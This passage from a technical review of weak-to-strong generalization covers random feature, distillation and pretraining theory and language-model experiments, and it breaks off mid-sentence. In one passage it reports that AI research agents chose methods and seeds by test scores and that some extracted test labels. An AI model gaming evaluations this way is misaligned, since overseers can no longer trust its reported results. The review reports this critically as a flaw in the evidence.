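In these examples, the teacher's mistakes come from noise in its training. The situation changes if they come from having too few units. For this case, Zeinalpour and Najafi return to the linear random feature model, in which $k$ of the $p$ inputs have variance 1 and the target depends only on these. The other $p-k$ inputs are weak, with a small combined variance. The teacher has $N_T$ random units and unlimited noiseless labels. The student has $N_S$ units of its own and trains to convergence on $m$ labels from the teacher.

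If $m$ and $N_S$ both exceed $p$, the student again copies the teacher. Otherwise, the smaller of $m$ and $N_S$ limits what the student can learn. If either is below $k$, the student always does worse than the teacher, because it cannot recover the target.

Suppose first that width is the limit and teacher labels are unlimited. The student then computes the projection of the teacher's function onto its own units. If the teacher has more than $k$ units and the dimension is high, nearly all of the teacher's error is a spurious part in the weak inputs, of which the student keeps a fraction $(N_S-k)/(p-k)$. The student's error is approximately

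$$L_{\mathrm{ST}}\approx\frac{N_S-k}{p-k}\,L_{\mathrm{TE}}+L_{\mathrm{ceiling}},$$

where $L_{\mathrm{ceiling}}$ is, as before, the student's error after training on true labels. Extra units lower the ceiling term, but they also let the student copy more of the spurious part. Inserting the formula for the teacher's error shows that the student gains if

$$N_S-k>\frac{(p-k)(N_T-k)}{p-N_T}.$$

The right side is always larger than $N_T-k$, so the student must have more units than the teacher. For example, suppose the target occupies 5% of the inputs and the teacher has 0.06 units per input. The best student then has about 0.15 units per input, and its error is a fifth of the teacher's. A student with one or more units per input would copy the teacher exactly.

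If the teacher has fewer than $k$ units, the condition becomes $N_S>2k-N_T$, so the student must again be wider than the teacher. When the number of labels $m$ is finite, it must also exceed a threshold, above which more labels only help.

When the number of labels $m$ is the limiting factor, the gain for an infinitely wide student occurs when $m$ is between $2k$ and $p$. The lower bound arises because the spurious part acts like label noise of variance $L_{\mathrm{TE}}$. Fitting $k$ coefficients to $m$ such labels leaves an error of about $L_{\mathrm{TE}}\,k/(m-k)$ when $m$ is much smaller than $p$, which is below $L_{\mathrm{TE}}$ only if $m>2k$. A narrower student has a smaller window, or none at all, because its own random units make its estimates noisier.

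The main simulation had $p=400$, $k=20$ and a teacher with 16 units. The theory predicts a gain in these ranges:

| Held fixed | Varied | Gain at low values | Gain at high values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 320 student units | teacher labels | 45 to 143 | 649 or more |
| 200 teacher labels | student units | 26 to 94 | more than 430 |

The gap in each row contains the point where the number of labels equals the number of units, which is the peak of double descent. A student with 200 teacher labels can therefore outperform the teacher with 50 units, do worse than the teacher with 200, and outperform it again with 500. The measured errors closely followed the formula for networks of this size, except near the peak.

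These thresholds give the sign of the gain but not its magnitude, which can be negligible for a teacher with fewer than $k$ units. Such a teacher makes most of its mistakes among the strong inputs, which all have the same variance, so the student cannot separate those mistakes from the target. By the formulas for a teacher's error, the teacher with 16 units has an error of about 0.37, of which only about a quarter lies in the weak inputs. That share goes to zero as all the sizes grow in proportion.

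The student must be wider than the teacher if its gain comes from the teacher having too few units, but not if the gain comes from noise in the teacher's training. The same division appears in Wu and colleagues' ridge regression results. Xu and colleagues argue separately that a larger student is more likely to gain because it can come closer to the average of all the teachers that could have produced it.

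### Features that differ from the teacher's

Two pretrained networks usually have different features, and this can help the student even if its features are no better. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a teacher with $d_w$ features and a student with $d_s$ features. Both can represent the target almost exactly, so nearly all of the teacher's error comes from noise in its $n$ true labels. The overlap $d_{s\wedge w}$, the sum of the squared cosines of the angles between the two feature spaces, measures how many dimensions they share.

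With noise of variance $\sigma^2$, Gaussian features and no penalty, the parts of the two errors that come from noise are

$$\text{teacher: }\;\frac{\sigma^2 d_w}{n-d_w-1},\qquad \text{student: }\;\frac{\sigma^2}{n-d_w-1}\Big(d_{s\wedge w}+\frac{d_s}{N}\,(d_w-d_{s\wedge w})\Big),$$

where $N$ is the number of teacher labels. The student inherits all of the noise in the shared dimensions. It cannot represent the rest, which therefore acts like independent label noise and averages out as $N$ grows.

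Dong and colleagues give the example of recognizing a car's brand. One model might use the logo and another the shape of the body. Both can identify the brand, but errors that depend on irrelevant details of the shape look random to the model that uses the logo.

In this framework, a strong model represents the target more accurately and usually with fewer features. The formula for the noise applies even if the student has neither advantage. Suppose the teacher has 200 features, the student has 100, and they share only one dimension, which contains the target. With 10,000 teacher labels, the student has 1.5% of the teacher's noise. If the models swap roles, the student has 200 features and 3% of the teacher's noise. Each model can outperform the other after learning from it, so neither is stronger in an absolute sense.

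The overlap cannot be zero if both models represent the target, since they must at least share the target. This matters for the synthetic experiments, where the target's average squared length was only about 0.0003 and the label noise in the main cases had variance 0.01. Because the target was so small, both models had small approximation errors, even though the teacher with the smallest overlap could represent less than a fifth of the target. This teacher would need tens of thousands of true labels to do better than always predicting zero. The experiments confirm the formula for the noise, but they do not show two models with different features solving the same problem.

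### Which mistakes the student copies

Mistakes outside the student's features average out, so the harmful ones are those that the student can represent. Let $T$ be the projection onto the functions the teacher can form, and $S$ the projection onto those the student can form. With unlimited data, the teacher computes $Tf^*$. Its student computes $STf^*$, whereas the same student trained on true labels would compute $Sf^*$. The squared distance between the two students is

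$$\|S(I-T)f^*\|^2 .$$

This is the part of the target that the teacher misses and the student can represent. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) proves a version for finite data, in which only each model's leading features matter. Wu, Zhang and colleagues obtain the same expression for how much a student is harmed by what its teacher misses.

If the student can represent everything, then $S$ changes nothing and the distance equals the teacher's error. For a student that trains to the end, more features therefore help if they cover the target but do harm if they also cover the teacher's mistakes.

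In an example by Xue and colleagues, the student's leading feature is the target $y$, and the teacher's is $\sqrt{0.6}\,y+\sqrt{0.4}\,\zeta$, where $\zeta$ is independent noise of variance 1. The teacher's error is 0.4 and the student's is 0.16, the square of the teacher's. The same relation holds for any student whose only useful feature is the target. The student still fits its training labels almost perfectly, because it also has a huge number of very weak random features, which it uses to memorize the part of each label that its leading feature doesn't fit. These weak features contribute almost nothing on new inputs.

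Xue and colleagues also estimated the size of $S(I-T)$ for real networks without using any labels. In one experiment, they paired a single student with 150 small transformer teachers on tasks that required predicting properties of molecules. The estimate correlated strongly with the student's error and distinguished the teachers more finely than their size did.

The classification model of Wu and Sahai separates the number of features from their quality even more clearly. Each network has a few favored features, one of which determines the true class, and many others of lower variance. In two simulations, the teacher had 50 true labels and 239 features. Its favored features had only about 1% more variance than the others, so its accuracy was close to chance.

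The two students differed in how much their favored features stood out:

| Student | Features | Favored features | Variance of favored features, relative to the rest | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,500 | 10 | 26 times | succeeds with enough teacher labels |
| B | 353 | 22 | 1.6 times | fails |

The simulations matched both predictions. Student B has more features than its teacher and can represent everything the teacher can, but this does not help because the true direction barely stands out. Wu and Sahai expect that even a student like A would start to imitate its teacher if the teacher's labels far outnumbered the student's features.

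### A large teacher and a small student

In practice, the teacher is more often the larger model. Knowledge distillation trains a small network on the predictions of a large one, usually because the small one takes less compute to run. The question in distillation is whether the student does better than it would have if trained on true labels. It normally cannot surpass its teacher.

If the teacher can form every function the student can, then $S(I-T)$ is zero, and the teacher misses nothing the student could learn. With unlimited data, the student then learns the same function from the teacher's predictions as from true labels. Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026), in *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*, prove this for generalized linear models, which include linear and logistic regression. They find that distillation only makes training more efficient, because the teacher's predictions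 don't contain the random noise in true labels.

Suppose the true label is $x_1+x_2$ plus noise of variance 3, the inputs are independent with variance 1, and the student sees only $x_1$. Even the best student leaves a variance of 4 unexplained in the true labels, but only 1 in the labels of a teacher that has learned $x_1+x_2$. The student therefore needs about a quarter as many teacher labels as true labels to reach the same accuracy. Without label noise, Xie and colleagues find no such benefit.

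When true labels are limited, the student can also learn parts of the target that it would not have learned by itself. In the model of Wu, Zhang and colleagues, a network that sees each of $N$ true labels once learns roughly the first $N^{1/\alpha}$ directions. A larger $\alpha$ means the eigenvalues shrink faster, which makes a network weaker in the sense used in this part of the paper. With $N=10{,}000$, a teacher with $\alpha=2$ learns about 100 directions, while a student with $\alpha=4$ learns only about 10.

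Let the target's squared coefficient along direction $k$ be $k^{-2}$. The part of the target beyond the first $K$ directions then has a squared length of about $1/K$, so the teacher's error is about 0.01 and that of a student trained on the true labels is about 0.1. With unlimited teacher labels, the student can train long enough to copy all 100 of the teacher's directions and also reach an error of about 0.01. The advantage grows like $N^{1/4}$ in this example.

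A student that surpasses its teacher stops training early to avoid the noise in the weak eigendirections. A small student with a large teacher instead trains until it has learned these directions, because along them the teacher's labels contain parts of the target that the teacher has already separated from the noise.

Part of the small student's advantage from teacher labels comes from extra training. The student takes unlimited steps on teacher labels but only $N$ steps on true labels, and the analysis does not cover a student that goes through its true labels repeatedly. In simulations with 100 inputs, Wu, Zhang and colleagues trained students on either 2,000 true labels or 500,000 teacher labels. The students trained on teacher labels had lower error than those trained on true labels, and their error was close to the teacher's. The advantage was larger when the student's eigenvalues shrank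 much faster than the teacher's.

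## Students that learn their features or start from pretraining

Almost every student so far had features that were fixed before training and weights that started at zero. In practical neural networks, training usually changes the features, and a student typically starts from pretrained weights.

### What freezing the bottom layer removes

If gradient descent also trains the bottom weights $u_i$ of the network $\sum_i w_i\,s(u_i\cdot x)$, the hidden units change during training, which theorists call feature learning.

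The first step already shows the effect. Let the inputs be standard Gaussian and let the target be $h(v\cdot x)$, a function of a single direction $v$ (a single-index model). Near the start of training, the network's output is small, and the step changes $u_i$ in proportion to

$$w_i\,\mathbb{E}\big[h(v\cdot x)\,s'(u_i\cdot x)\,x\big].$$

In high dimensions a random $u_i$ is nearly perpendicular to $v$, so the expression is approximately a multiple of $u_i$ plus $w_i\,\mathbb{E}[h'(z)]\,\mathbb{E}[s'(u_i\cdot x)]\,v$, where $z$ is standard Gaussian. All the units therefore move along the line of $v$, the direction the target depends on. This changes the network's kernel and gives functions of $v\cdot x$ larger eigenvalues. With a frozen bottom layer and no preferred direction, a function of $v\cdot x$ has the same eigenvalues as that function of any other direction. *Alternating Gradient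 Flows* (2025) reviews work showing that one such step can greatly improve on random features if the step size is scaled suitably.

The useful term vanishes if $\mathbb{E}[h'(z)]=0$, as it does for $z^2-1$ and $z^3-3z$. The information exponent of $h$ is the lowest positive degree in its expansion into Hermite polynomials ($z$, $z^2-1$, $z^3-3z$ and so on), which are orthogonal for Gaussian inputs. The first step finds the direction easily when the exponent is 1 but finds almost nothing when it is 3, and gradient descent from a random start then needs many more examples.

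Training all the weights does not guarantee feature learning. In the lazy regime, a network stays so close to its linear approximation around the starting weights that it behaves like a linear model with fixed features. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) traces this behavior to the scale of the model more than to its width. If a network's output starts at zero and is multiplied by 1,000, the unscaled output only has to change by 0.001 to fit labels of size 1. The weights therefore barely move, and the features stay nearly the same. Almost any model can be made lazy this way. In a two-layer ReLU network, large random starting weights have the same effect.

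The conclusions about fixed features, including the lower bound on the student's error, therefore also hold for a lazy student whose output starts at zero, but with a different kernel.

### How much fixed features cost

In *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019) calculate what random feature networks can represent when inputs and bottom weights are uniform on a sphere. If the width is above $d^{\ell}$ and below $d^{\ell+1}$, each by a factor of a small power of $d$, a network with unlimited data learns the target's components up to degree $\ell$ and essentially nothing else. Learning a polynomial of degree $k$ therefore takes more than about $d^k$ units. Oliveira and Paquette find the same threshold for their teachers, but Ghorbani and colleagues' theorem does not need Gaussian universality.

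In simulations with a simple quadratic target in $d$ dimensions, with $d$ between 20 and 100, random feature networks did no better than a constant prediction. A network with suitably chosen bottom weights can approximate the same target with on the order of $d$ units.

The gap is widest when the target is a single hidden unit, $s(v\cdot x)$. A network with one unit can represent this target exactly, and gradient descent on that unit can find $v$ efficiently. For a ReLU target, the formula of Ghorbani and colleagues implies that a random feature network misses 18% of the target's squared length at widths between $d$ and $d^2$, and 2.3% at widths between $d^2$ and $d^3$.

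*On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (Yehudai and Shamir, 2019) proves that, unless the number of random features or the size of the top-layer weights grows exponentially with $d$, there is a ReLU unit that the network cannot approximate to better than a constant error. This unit is a worst case that depends on which random features were drawn, whereas the result of Ghorbani and colleagues holds for any unit chosen in advance.

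Fixed features also require more data. A kernel method that treats all directions alike needs about $d^3$ examples to learn any part of $x_1^3-3x_1$, which is a million in 100 dimensions. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025) proves that two-layer networks with trained features need only about $d$ examples, up to logarithmic factors, for a broad class of functions of a few projections of Gaussian inputs. No method can do much better, and gradient descent achieves this only if it trains the bottom layer for a number of steps that grows with $d$.

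These separations concern networks trained on true labels, but a student that learns from a teacher has to find the right features despite the teacher's mistakes.

### A student that learns what its teacher cannot represent

Song and Yun analyze such a student in *From Linear to Nonlinear*. Each input has three patches in random order. One is Gaussian noise, and the other two are signals that indicate the class, $y=+1$ or $y=-1$. An easy signal is always the same vector $\mu_y$. A hard signal is either $\nu_y$ or $-\nu_y$. In images of dogs, for example, the face might be the easy signal and the tail the hard one. Some inputs have only easy signals, some have only hard signals, and some have one of each.

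The teacher applies one linear filter to each patch and adds up the results. A linear filter gives opposite outputs for $\nu_y$ and $-\nu_y$, so the teacher can do no better than chance on inputs that contain only hard signals. Its error rate is therefore at least half the share of such inputs. Training on true labels brings it close to this minimum.

The student has many filters, each followed by a ReLU, and trains them from small random values. One filter can respond to $\nu_y$ and another to $-\nu_y$, so the student can use both as evidence for the same class.

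The student learns the hard signals from the mixed inputs, which contain both an easy and a hard signal. The teacher labels these inputs correctly because of the easy signal, so each input pairs a hard signal with a correct label. On inputs with only hard signals, half of the teacher's labels are wrong, and at first the effects of the correct and wrong labels cancel.

What happens next depends on the number $n$ of teacher labels. When data are scarce, the student fits its labels mostly by memorizing the noise patches. Whether it also learns the hard signals depends on

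$$\frac{n\,p_b^2\,\|\nu\|^4}{\sigma^4 d},$$

where $p_b$ is the share of mixed inputs and $\sigma$ the noise level per coordinate. Above a certain constant, the student's error is far below the teacher's although it fits every wrong label. Below another constant, its error rate is at least 12% of the share of hard-only inputs.

When data are abundant, the student learns both kinds of signal before it memorizes noise. The theorem guarantees a stopping time at which the student predicts the true class of every training input, including those the teacher mislabeled, and is almost always right on new inputs. In Oh, Song and Yun's simulations, longer training undid this gain. They have not proved that it does, but they suggest that once the student classifies the correctly labeled examples by a wide margin, the gradients from those examples nearly vanish. The mislabeled examples still have large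 gradients, which push the student to unlearn the hard signals.

The main simulation used 2,000 dimensions, 50 filters per class and 30% hard-only inputs. The teacher's accuracy was 85.1%, almost exactly the best a linear filter can achieve. With 75 teacher labels, where the ratio in the formula is about 0.5, the student ended near the teacher's accuracy. With 2,000 labels, where the ratio is about 13.5, it ended above the teacher's accuracy. With 20,000 labels, its accuracy was almost perfect early in training and then fell. All three predicted outcomes appeared, although these sizes do not meet the theorem's conditions (by its definition, scarce data would mean fewer than about 114 labels here).

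A test on pairs of handwritten digits, some of them dimmed to 2% of their brightness, gave less clear results. The student's average accuracy was 84.6% with 500 teacher labels, 88.5% with 1,500 and 86.6% with 2,500, against about 86% for the teacher. It varied by 1 to 4 percentage points between runs.

The biggest change from the random feature model is that the student recovers something its teacher cannot represent. Feature learning is not the reason, since a student with two fixed features can do the same. Suppose the features are $y$ times the number of easy signals in the input and $y$ times the number of hard signals. For the proportions in the simulation (40% easy-only, 30% mixed, 30% hard-only), least squares on the teacher's labels gives them coefficients of 0.57 and 0.09. The second coefficient is positive, so this student classifies every hard-only input correctly without early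 stopping.

The key assumption is that easy and hard signals occur together. In the random feature model on the sphere, by contrast, components of different degrees are uncorrelated, so a teacher that has learned the linear part of a target provides no information about a quadratic part it missed. Feature learning also lets the student find the hard signals starting from random filters.

Early stopping still matters for these students when labels are plentiful, because it keeps them from losing signals they have already learned. For a random feature student, its purpose is to prevent the student from copying the teacher's noise.

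### Why a pretrained student can win by any margin

The lower bound on the student's error requires the student to start from zero. An example with two fixed features shows how much difference a pretrained start can make.

Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be eigendirections with eigenvalues 1 and 0.0001, and let the target be $0.1e_1+0.995e_2$. The teacher has learned only the first term, so it computes $0.1e_1$ and has an error of 0.99. A student that starts from zero can at best copy this function, so its error is at least 0.99.

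Now suppose pretraining has taught the student the second part, so that it starts at $0.995e_2$ with an error of 0.01. Training on the teacher's labels pulls its coefficient of $e_1$ up to 0.1 and its coefficient of $e_2$ down to 0. The first change is useful and fast, and the second is harmful and slow:

$$L_{\mathrm{ST}}(t)=0.01\,e^{-2t}+0.99\,\big(1-e^{-0.0001t}\big)^2 .$$

| Time | Error from the part not yet learned | Error from the part forgotten | Student error |
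|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 0.00000006 | 0.00000036 | 0.0000004 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| no stop | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

At $t=6$ the student's error is over two million times smaller than the teacher's. Making the second eigenvalue smaller increases this ratio without limit.

This student was better than its teacher before it saw any labels, so most of the margin comes from pretraining. But training on the teacher's labels still reduced the student's error from 0.01 to almost zero. This training also helps when neither model is good alone. If the two parts of the target have equal length, the teacher and the pretrained student both start with error 0.5. At $t=8$ the student again has an error of about 0.0000004, while a student that starts from zero cannot get below 0.19, whatever features it has.

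The order of learning still determines the outcome. If the student had already learned $e_1$ and had to learn $e_2$, it would forget $e_1$ long before it learned $e_2$, and its error would never fall much below 0.5.

### Pretraining on the hard part of a task

Moniri and Hassani prove a similar result for networks that learn their bottom weights. Their target is the sum of an easy function, with information exponent 1, and a hard function, with a higher exponent. Each depends on a different direction. They compare the target to holding a conversation in an unfamiliar language, where the vocabulary is easy to learn but specific to the task, and logical reasoning is hard to learn but useful for many tasks.

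The teacher starts from random weights and takes one gradient step on true labels. In the high-dimensional limit, its bottom-layer weights then align with the easy direction but not with the hard one. The student's weights start out aligned with the hard direction, to represent pretraining on other tasks. After one gradient step on the teacher's labels, the student's weights align with both directions.

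As in the example with two features, the student combines its own knowledge with the teacher's, and too much training can make it forget. However, the theorem is weaker than that example, because it proves only that the weights align with both directions to some extent and doesn't give the error of either network.

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) assumes less prior knowledge of the target and analyzes many steps of training. The target is a sum of several tasks, each a function of one direction. For each task, the student is given an $s$-dimensional subspace that contains the direction, but not the direction itself. The teacher is a small network that specializes in one of the tasks. It labels inputs that lie almost entirely in that task's subspace, and the student trains on a nonlinear transformation of these labels.

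Up to logarithmic factors, about $s^{3/2}$ labels are enough for the student to find the direction, regardless of the input dimension. For $s=100$ that is on the order of 1,000 labels. The student also keeps its performance on the other tasks if it uses enough hidden units for them. Fine-tuning on true labels can make it forget tasks whose directions are similar to the one it is learning. That comparison does not isolate the effect of the teacher, because the fine-tuned student's inputs also come from all directions and its labels are untransformed.

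On the teacher's own task, Awano and Suzuki guarantee only that the student's error falls to a level set by the teacher's mistakes, so they do not prove that the student does better than the teacher on this task. The student does better on the whole target because it retains the other tasks, which the teacher never learned.

### A warm start in a single-index model

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting in which the student cannot succeed without pretraining. The target is $f(v_*\cdot x)$, where the function $f$ is known and the unit vector $v_*$ is unknown. The teacher is $f(v_{\mathrm{weak}}\cdot x)$, where $v_{\mathrm{weak}}$ has a positive overlap with $v_*$. The student is $f(w\cdot x)$, trained by taking one gradient step on $w$ per label and rescaling $w$ to length 1 after each step. The information exponent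 of $f$ is at least 3, and the number of labels is proportional to the input dimension $d$.

The inputs are Gaussian with extra variance along one direction $v$, which is partly aligned with $v_*$. Pretraining finds the direction of largest variance in unlabeled inputs, and the student starts from that direction. The teacher is a fixed direction and is not pretrained.

At a random start, the overlap between $w$ and $v_*$ is of order $1/\sqrt d$, or about 0.01 in 10,000 dimensions. With so few labels, a student that starts there makes essentially no progress toward $v_*$, even if the labels are true, so it does worse than the teacher.

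A pretrained start can place $w$ in a region where its overlap with $v_*$ is at least some constant $\tau$. Within this region, the pull toward the target is strong enough to keep the student from leaving. If there are $\alpha d$ labels and $d$ is large, the average squared distance to the target satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\|w-v_*\|^2\;\le\;r\,(2-2\tau)+(1-r)\left(\frac{7\delta G}{\mu}+\frac{2\phi^2}{\mu^2}\right),\qquad r=e^{-\alpha\delta\mu}.$$

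Here $\delta$ sets the step size, $G$ measures the gradient noise, $\mu$ measures how strongly the true loss curves upward around the target, and $\phi$ bounds how far the teacher's mistakes can shift the average gradient. As the number of labels grows, the bound falls from $2-2\tau$ toward a floor that depends on the step size and the teacher's mistakes.

This bound does not show that the student beats its teacher. If the teacher lies in the region, the floor is at least twice the teacher's squared distance to the target. This is because the student's loss has zero gradient at $w=v_{\mathrm{weak}}$, which is possible within the region only if $\|v_{\mathrm{weak}}-v_*\|\le\phi/\mu$. The student would beat a teacher outside the region, but the theorem also requires $\phi$ to be small, which nearly rules out such a teacher.

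The evidence for an actual gain comes from simulations. A student whose initial overlap with the target was 0.1 never surpassed its teacher. Students with an overlap of 0.7 or more quickly surpassed theirs, then slowly drifted back toward the teacher's error as training continued. Students that started up to about 50 degrees from the target could succeed, although the theory guarantees success only within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees for the three activation functions that Yao and colleagues worked out.

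Early stopping thus remains useful here, but width alone no longer gives the student an advantage, because a hard target is combined with few labels. Ghorbani and colleagues showed that a kernel method with a number of labels proportional to $d$ learns at most the linear part of a target on the sphere, so a random feature student would also fail on such a hard target. The student of Medvedev and colleagues can do without pretraining because it has unlimited labels. Yao and colleagues also see no contradiction, since they accept that such models can gain without pretraining, and their claim that pretraining is necessary covers only large language models.

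## What the results say about large pretrained systems

The theory began as an attempt to explain experiments on language models. Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, ran these experiments to study a problem they expected in the future, when people may have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A small language model stood in for the human supervisor, and a large one for the more capable system.

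### The 2023 experiments

The models came from the GPT-4 family and were trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. Pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest. In the best-known comparisons, the teacher was about as capable as GPT-2, a model from 2019. The student was GPT-4, except on one task, where it was a model at the level of GPT-3.5.

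Burns and colleagues fine-tuned the teacher (trained the pretrained model further) on true labels for one task. They then fine-tuned the student on the teacher's labels for new examples. To find the ceiling for the PGR, they fine-tuned a copy of the student on true labels. Later work, such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), follows the same steps.

| Task | What the model predicts | PGR with plain fine-tuning | Effect of a larger student on the PGR |
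|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | one of two answers | above 20% even with very weak teachers, often above 50% for the largest students | rises |
| Chess puzzles | the best first move | near zero with the smallest teachers, above 40% for some pairs of similar size | falls |
| Reward modeling | which of two chatbot answers people prefer | about 10%, almost never above 20% | little change |

Reward modeling had the weakest results, although it is the task closest to how companies train assistants.

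On the language tasks, it helped a great deal to use a training objective that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even where they contradict the teacher. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. In reward modeling, training the student first on the text of the chatbot answers, without the human preferences, added 10 to 20 percentage points. No method worked in all three settings.

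In reward modeling, stopping training at the best point according to true labels added only about 5 points to the PGR, a third of what it added on the language tasks. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before the end of the first pass through the data. The student was learning the teacher's systematic mistakes rather than memorizing individual labels, since it had not yet seen any example twice.

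### Experiments since then

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine AI agents, all copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion. The main task was again to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days.

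That number probably overstates the progress. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the PGR of each submission, so they could choose methods and even random seeds by their test scores. Some also found ways to extract the test labels. Results on other tasks are better evidence. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the same study, reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematical answers and 0.47 on checking code, about twice the score of the best human-tuned method. The second-best method reached 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse on code.

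The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, with Anthropic's production systems. It improved the result by half a point, which is within the noise. (Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method. The full account by Wen, Qiu and colleagues identifies it as one that had scored 0.78.)

Most of the successful methods use what the student learned in pretraining. The one tried on Sonnet 4 takes the student's own predictions before any fine-tuning, estimates the teacher's error rate on different kinds of examples, and combines the two into corrected labels. But one method with a PGR of 0.68 uses only the teacher's labels and confidence. The student first trains on the half of the examples where the teacher is most confident, then on all of them with half the step size. This method is closer to the theory, in which the order and length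 of training determine how many of the teacher's mistakes the student copies.

A method can close nearly the whole gap between two small models on some tasks, but no one has yet shown a comparable result for a large production model.

### Is pretraining necessary?

Medvedev and colleagues proved that a random feature student can surpass its teacher without any pretraining, so weak-to-strong generalization does not always require pretraining. One can still object that language models might need it because they are so different from random feature networks.

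Yao and colleagues take this position. They evaluated hundreds of checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different stages of pretraining) from two open families of language models, Pythia and OLMo. Students began to surpass their teachers only at later checkpoints, and the change was so abrupt that they call it a phase transition. An early checkpoint has as many units as the finished model, so size alone was not enough for a student to surpass its teacher in these experiments.

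*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on the other side. Language models were trained from scratch only on the predictions of other language models, and some students that were larger than their teachers surpassed them.

The two findings are compatible if the results depend on the number of teacher labels. In the runs where Busbridge and colleagues varied the amount of data, students trained on 8 to 512 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than fine-tuning normally uses. The theory also separates students with unlimited teacher labels, which can do without pretraining, from students with few.

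### Why large students surpass their teachers

Language models may surpass their teachers for a different reason than random feature networks do. A pretrained student may already be able to do the task and use the teacher's labels only to identify which task to do.

Two observations by Burns and colleagues support this explanation. With five correctly labeled examples in the prompt, their largest models did about as well on many tasks as they did after fine-tuning on true labels. A prompt does not change the weights, so the models must already have had the ability. When the five labels came from a weak teacher instead, the largest students did about as well as they did after plain fine-tuning on the teacher's labels.

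Among the language models, larger students also agreed with the teacher less often than smaller ones on examples the teacher had labeled wrongly, even without early stopping. By contrast, in random feature models where width is the limiting factor, a wider student trained to the end copies more of the teacher's mistakes. However, the larger language models had also received much more pretraining, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of what they learned in pretraining.

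These explanations may be compatible. Pretraining may have given the student features that make the true task easy to learn and the teacher's mistakes hard to learn. Early stopping would then work just as it does in a random feature network. This is plausible, but it would mean that pretraining caused the favorable eigenvalues. The proven exponents would not apply, because their proofs require the teacher and student to draw their units from the same distribution.

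### Does fine-tuning behave like a kernel method?

The link between the theory and language models would be much tighter if fine-tuning were itself approximately a linear training problem. The argument that it is treats fine-tuning as lazy training, in which the weights move so little that the output stays close to a linear function of them:

$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

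Here $\theta_0$ stands for the pretrained weights, and $\nabla f$ gives the rate at which the output changes with each weight. The entries of $\nabla f(x;\theta_0)$ act as fixed features, and the weight changes act as trainable top weights. The change in the output then has its own kernel and eigendirections.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues use this argument to justify a linear model of teaching. They cite Malladi and colleagues, who found in 2023 that kernel regression approximately describes the fine-tuning of language models.

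Even if the approximation is accurate, a pretrained model differs from the random feature model in two ways. Its features come from pretraining, so they can suit the task far better than random ones. Its output also starts at $f(x;\theta_0)$, which need not be zero, so the lower bound of roughly the square of the teacher's error applies only if the output for the new task starts at zero, as it does when the researcher adds a new output layer with zero weights.

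The main evidence against a fixed-feature view comes from linear probes. A probe is a linear classifier that reads the activations of a model's last layer while the model itself stays unchanged. On a subset of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues trained two probes on true labels, one before and one after fine-tuning on the teacher's labels, and compared them with full fine-tuning on true labels:

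| Procedure | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe on the pretrained model | 72% |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's labels, then a probe | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on true labels | 82% |

Fine-tuning on the teacher's labels made the true answer easier to read from the last layer, so the activations there must have changed. The probe was also more accurate than the student's own predictions.

This rules out a frozen last layer, but not the kernel approximation. Under that approximation, the lower layers still change slightly, and the student's new output is one linear combination of the new activations. A probe could improve just by combining this output with information that was there before. A more direct test would compare the fine-tuned student's predictions with those of the linear approximation, trained on the same teacher labels.

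The argument is weakest for long training. Busbridge and colleagues' student models start from random weights and learn to model English text, and it is hard to see how they could do so while their features stay almost fixed. The argument also doesn't cover the prompting results, because prompting doesn't change any weights.

### Do gains vanish with longer training?

A random feature student with unlimited teacher labels loses all its gain over the teacher if it trains to convergence. The falling accuracy in reward modeling matches the direction of this prediction. But Burns and colleagues stopped training long before their students fully copied their teachers, so the gains shrank but did not vanish.

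The fall might also occur because a pretrained student forgets what it knew before, which would produce the same curve. The experiments of Busbridge and colleagues are more informative here because their students train from scratch and have no earlier knowledge to forget.

### Is there a best number of teacher labels?

Zeinalpour and Najafi predict that some students do best with an intermediate number of teacher labels. They cite Busbridge and colleagues as evidence that this also happens in language models, and an appendix to the cited paper does report the reversal they describe.

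Busbridge and colleagues measure a model by its cross-entropy, which is lower when the model assigns a higher probability to the word that comes next. They trained students on increasing amounts of teacher-labeled text. When a student was larger than its teacher, its cross-entropy fell below the teacher's, then rose until it matched. They give the same reason as the theorists for the eventual match, which is that a larger student can represent the teacher's function, so with enough examples it learns to copy the teacher. They add that this does not explain why the student is better than the teacher at intermediate amounts of text.

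The result supports the prediction, with some limits. As the amount of text grew, each student saw more labels and took more training steps, so the curve does not show which of the two eliminated the gain. In the random feature model, either can eliminate it. One could separate the two effects by training one student for several passes over a small set of labels and another for the same number of steps on fresh labels. The single-pass results of Burns and colleagues have the same ambiguity.

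The experiment also differs from fine-tuning in that its labels were the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which contain much more information than a single answer.

Nor does the scaling law in the paper's title describe the reversal. Its form is

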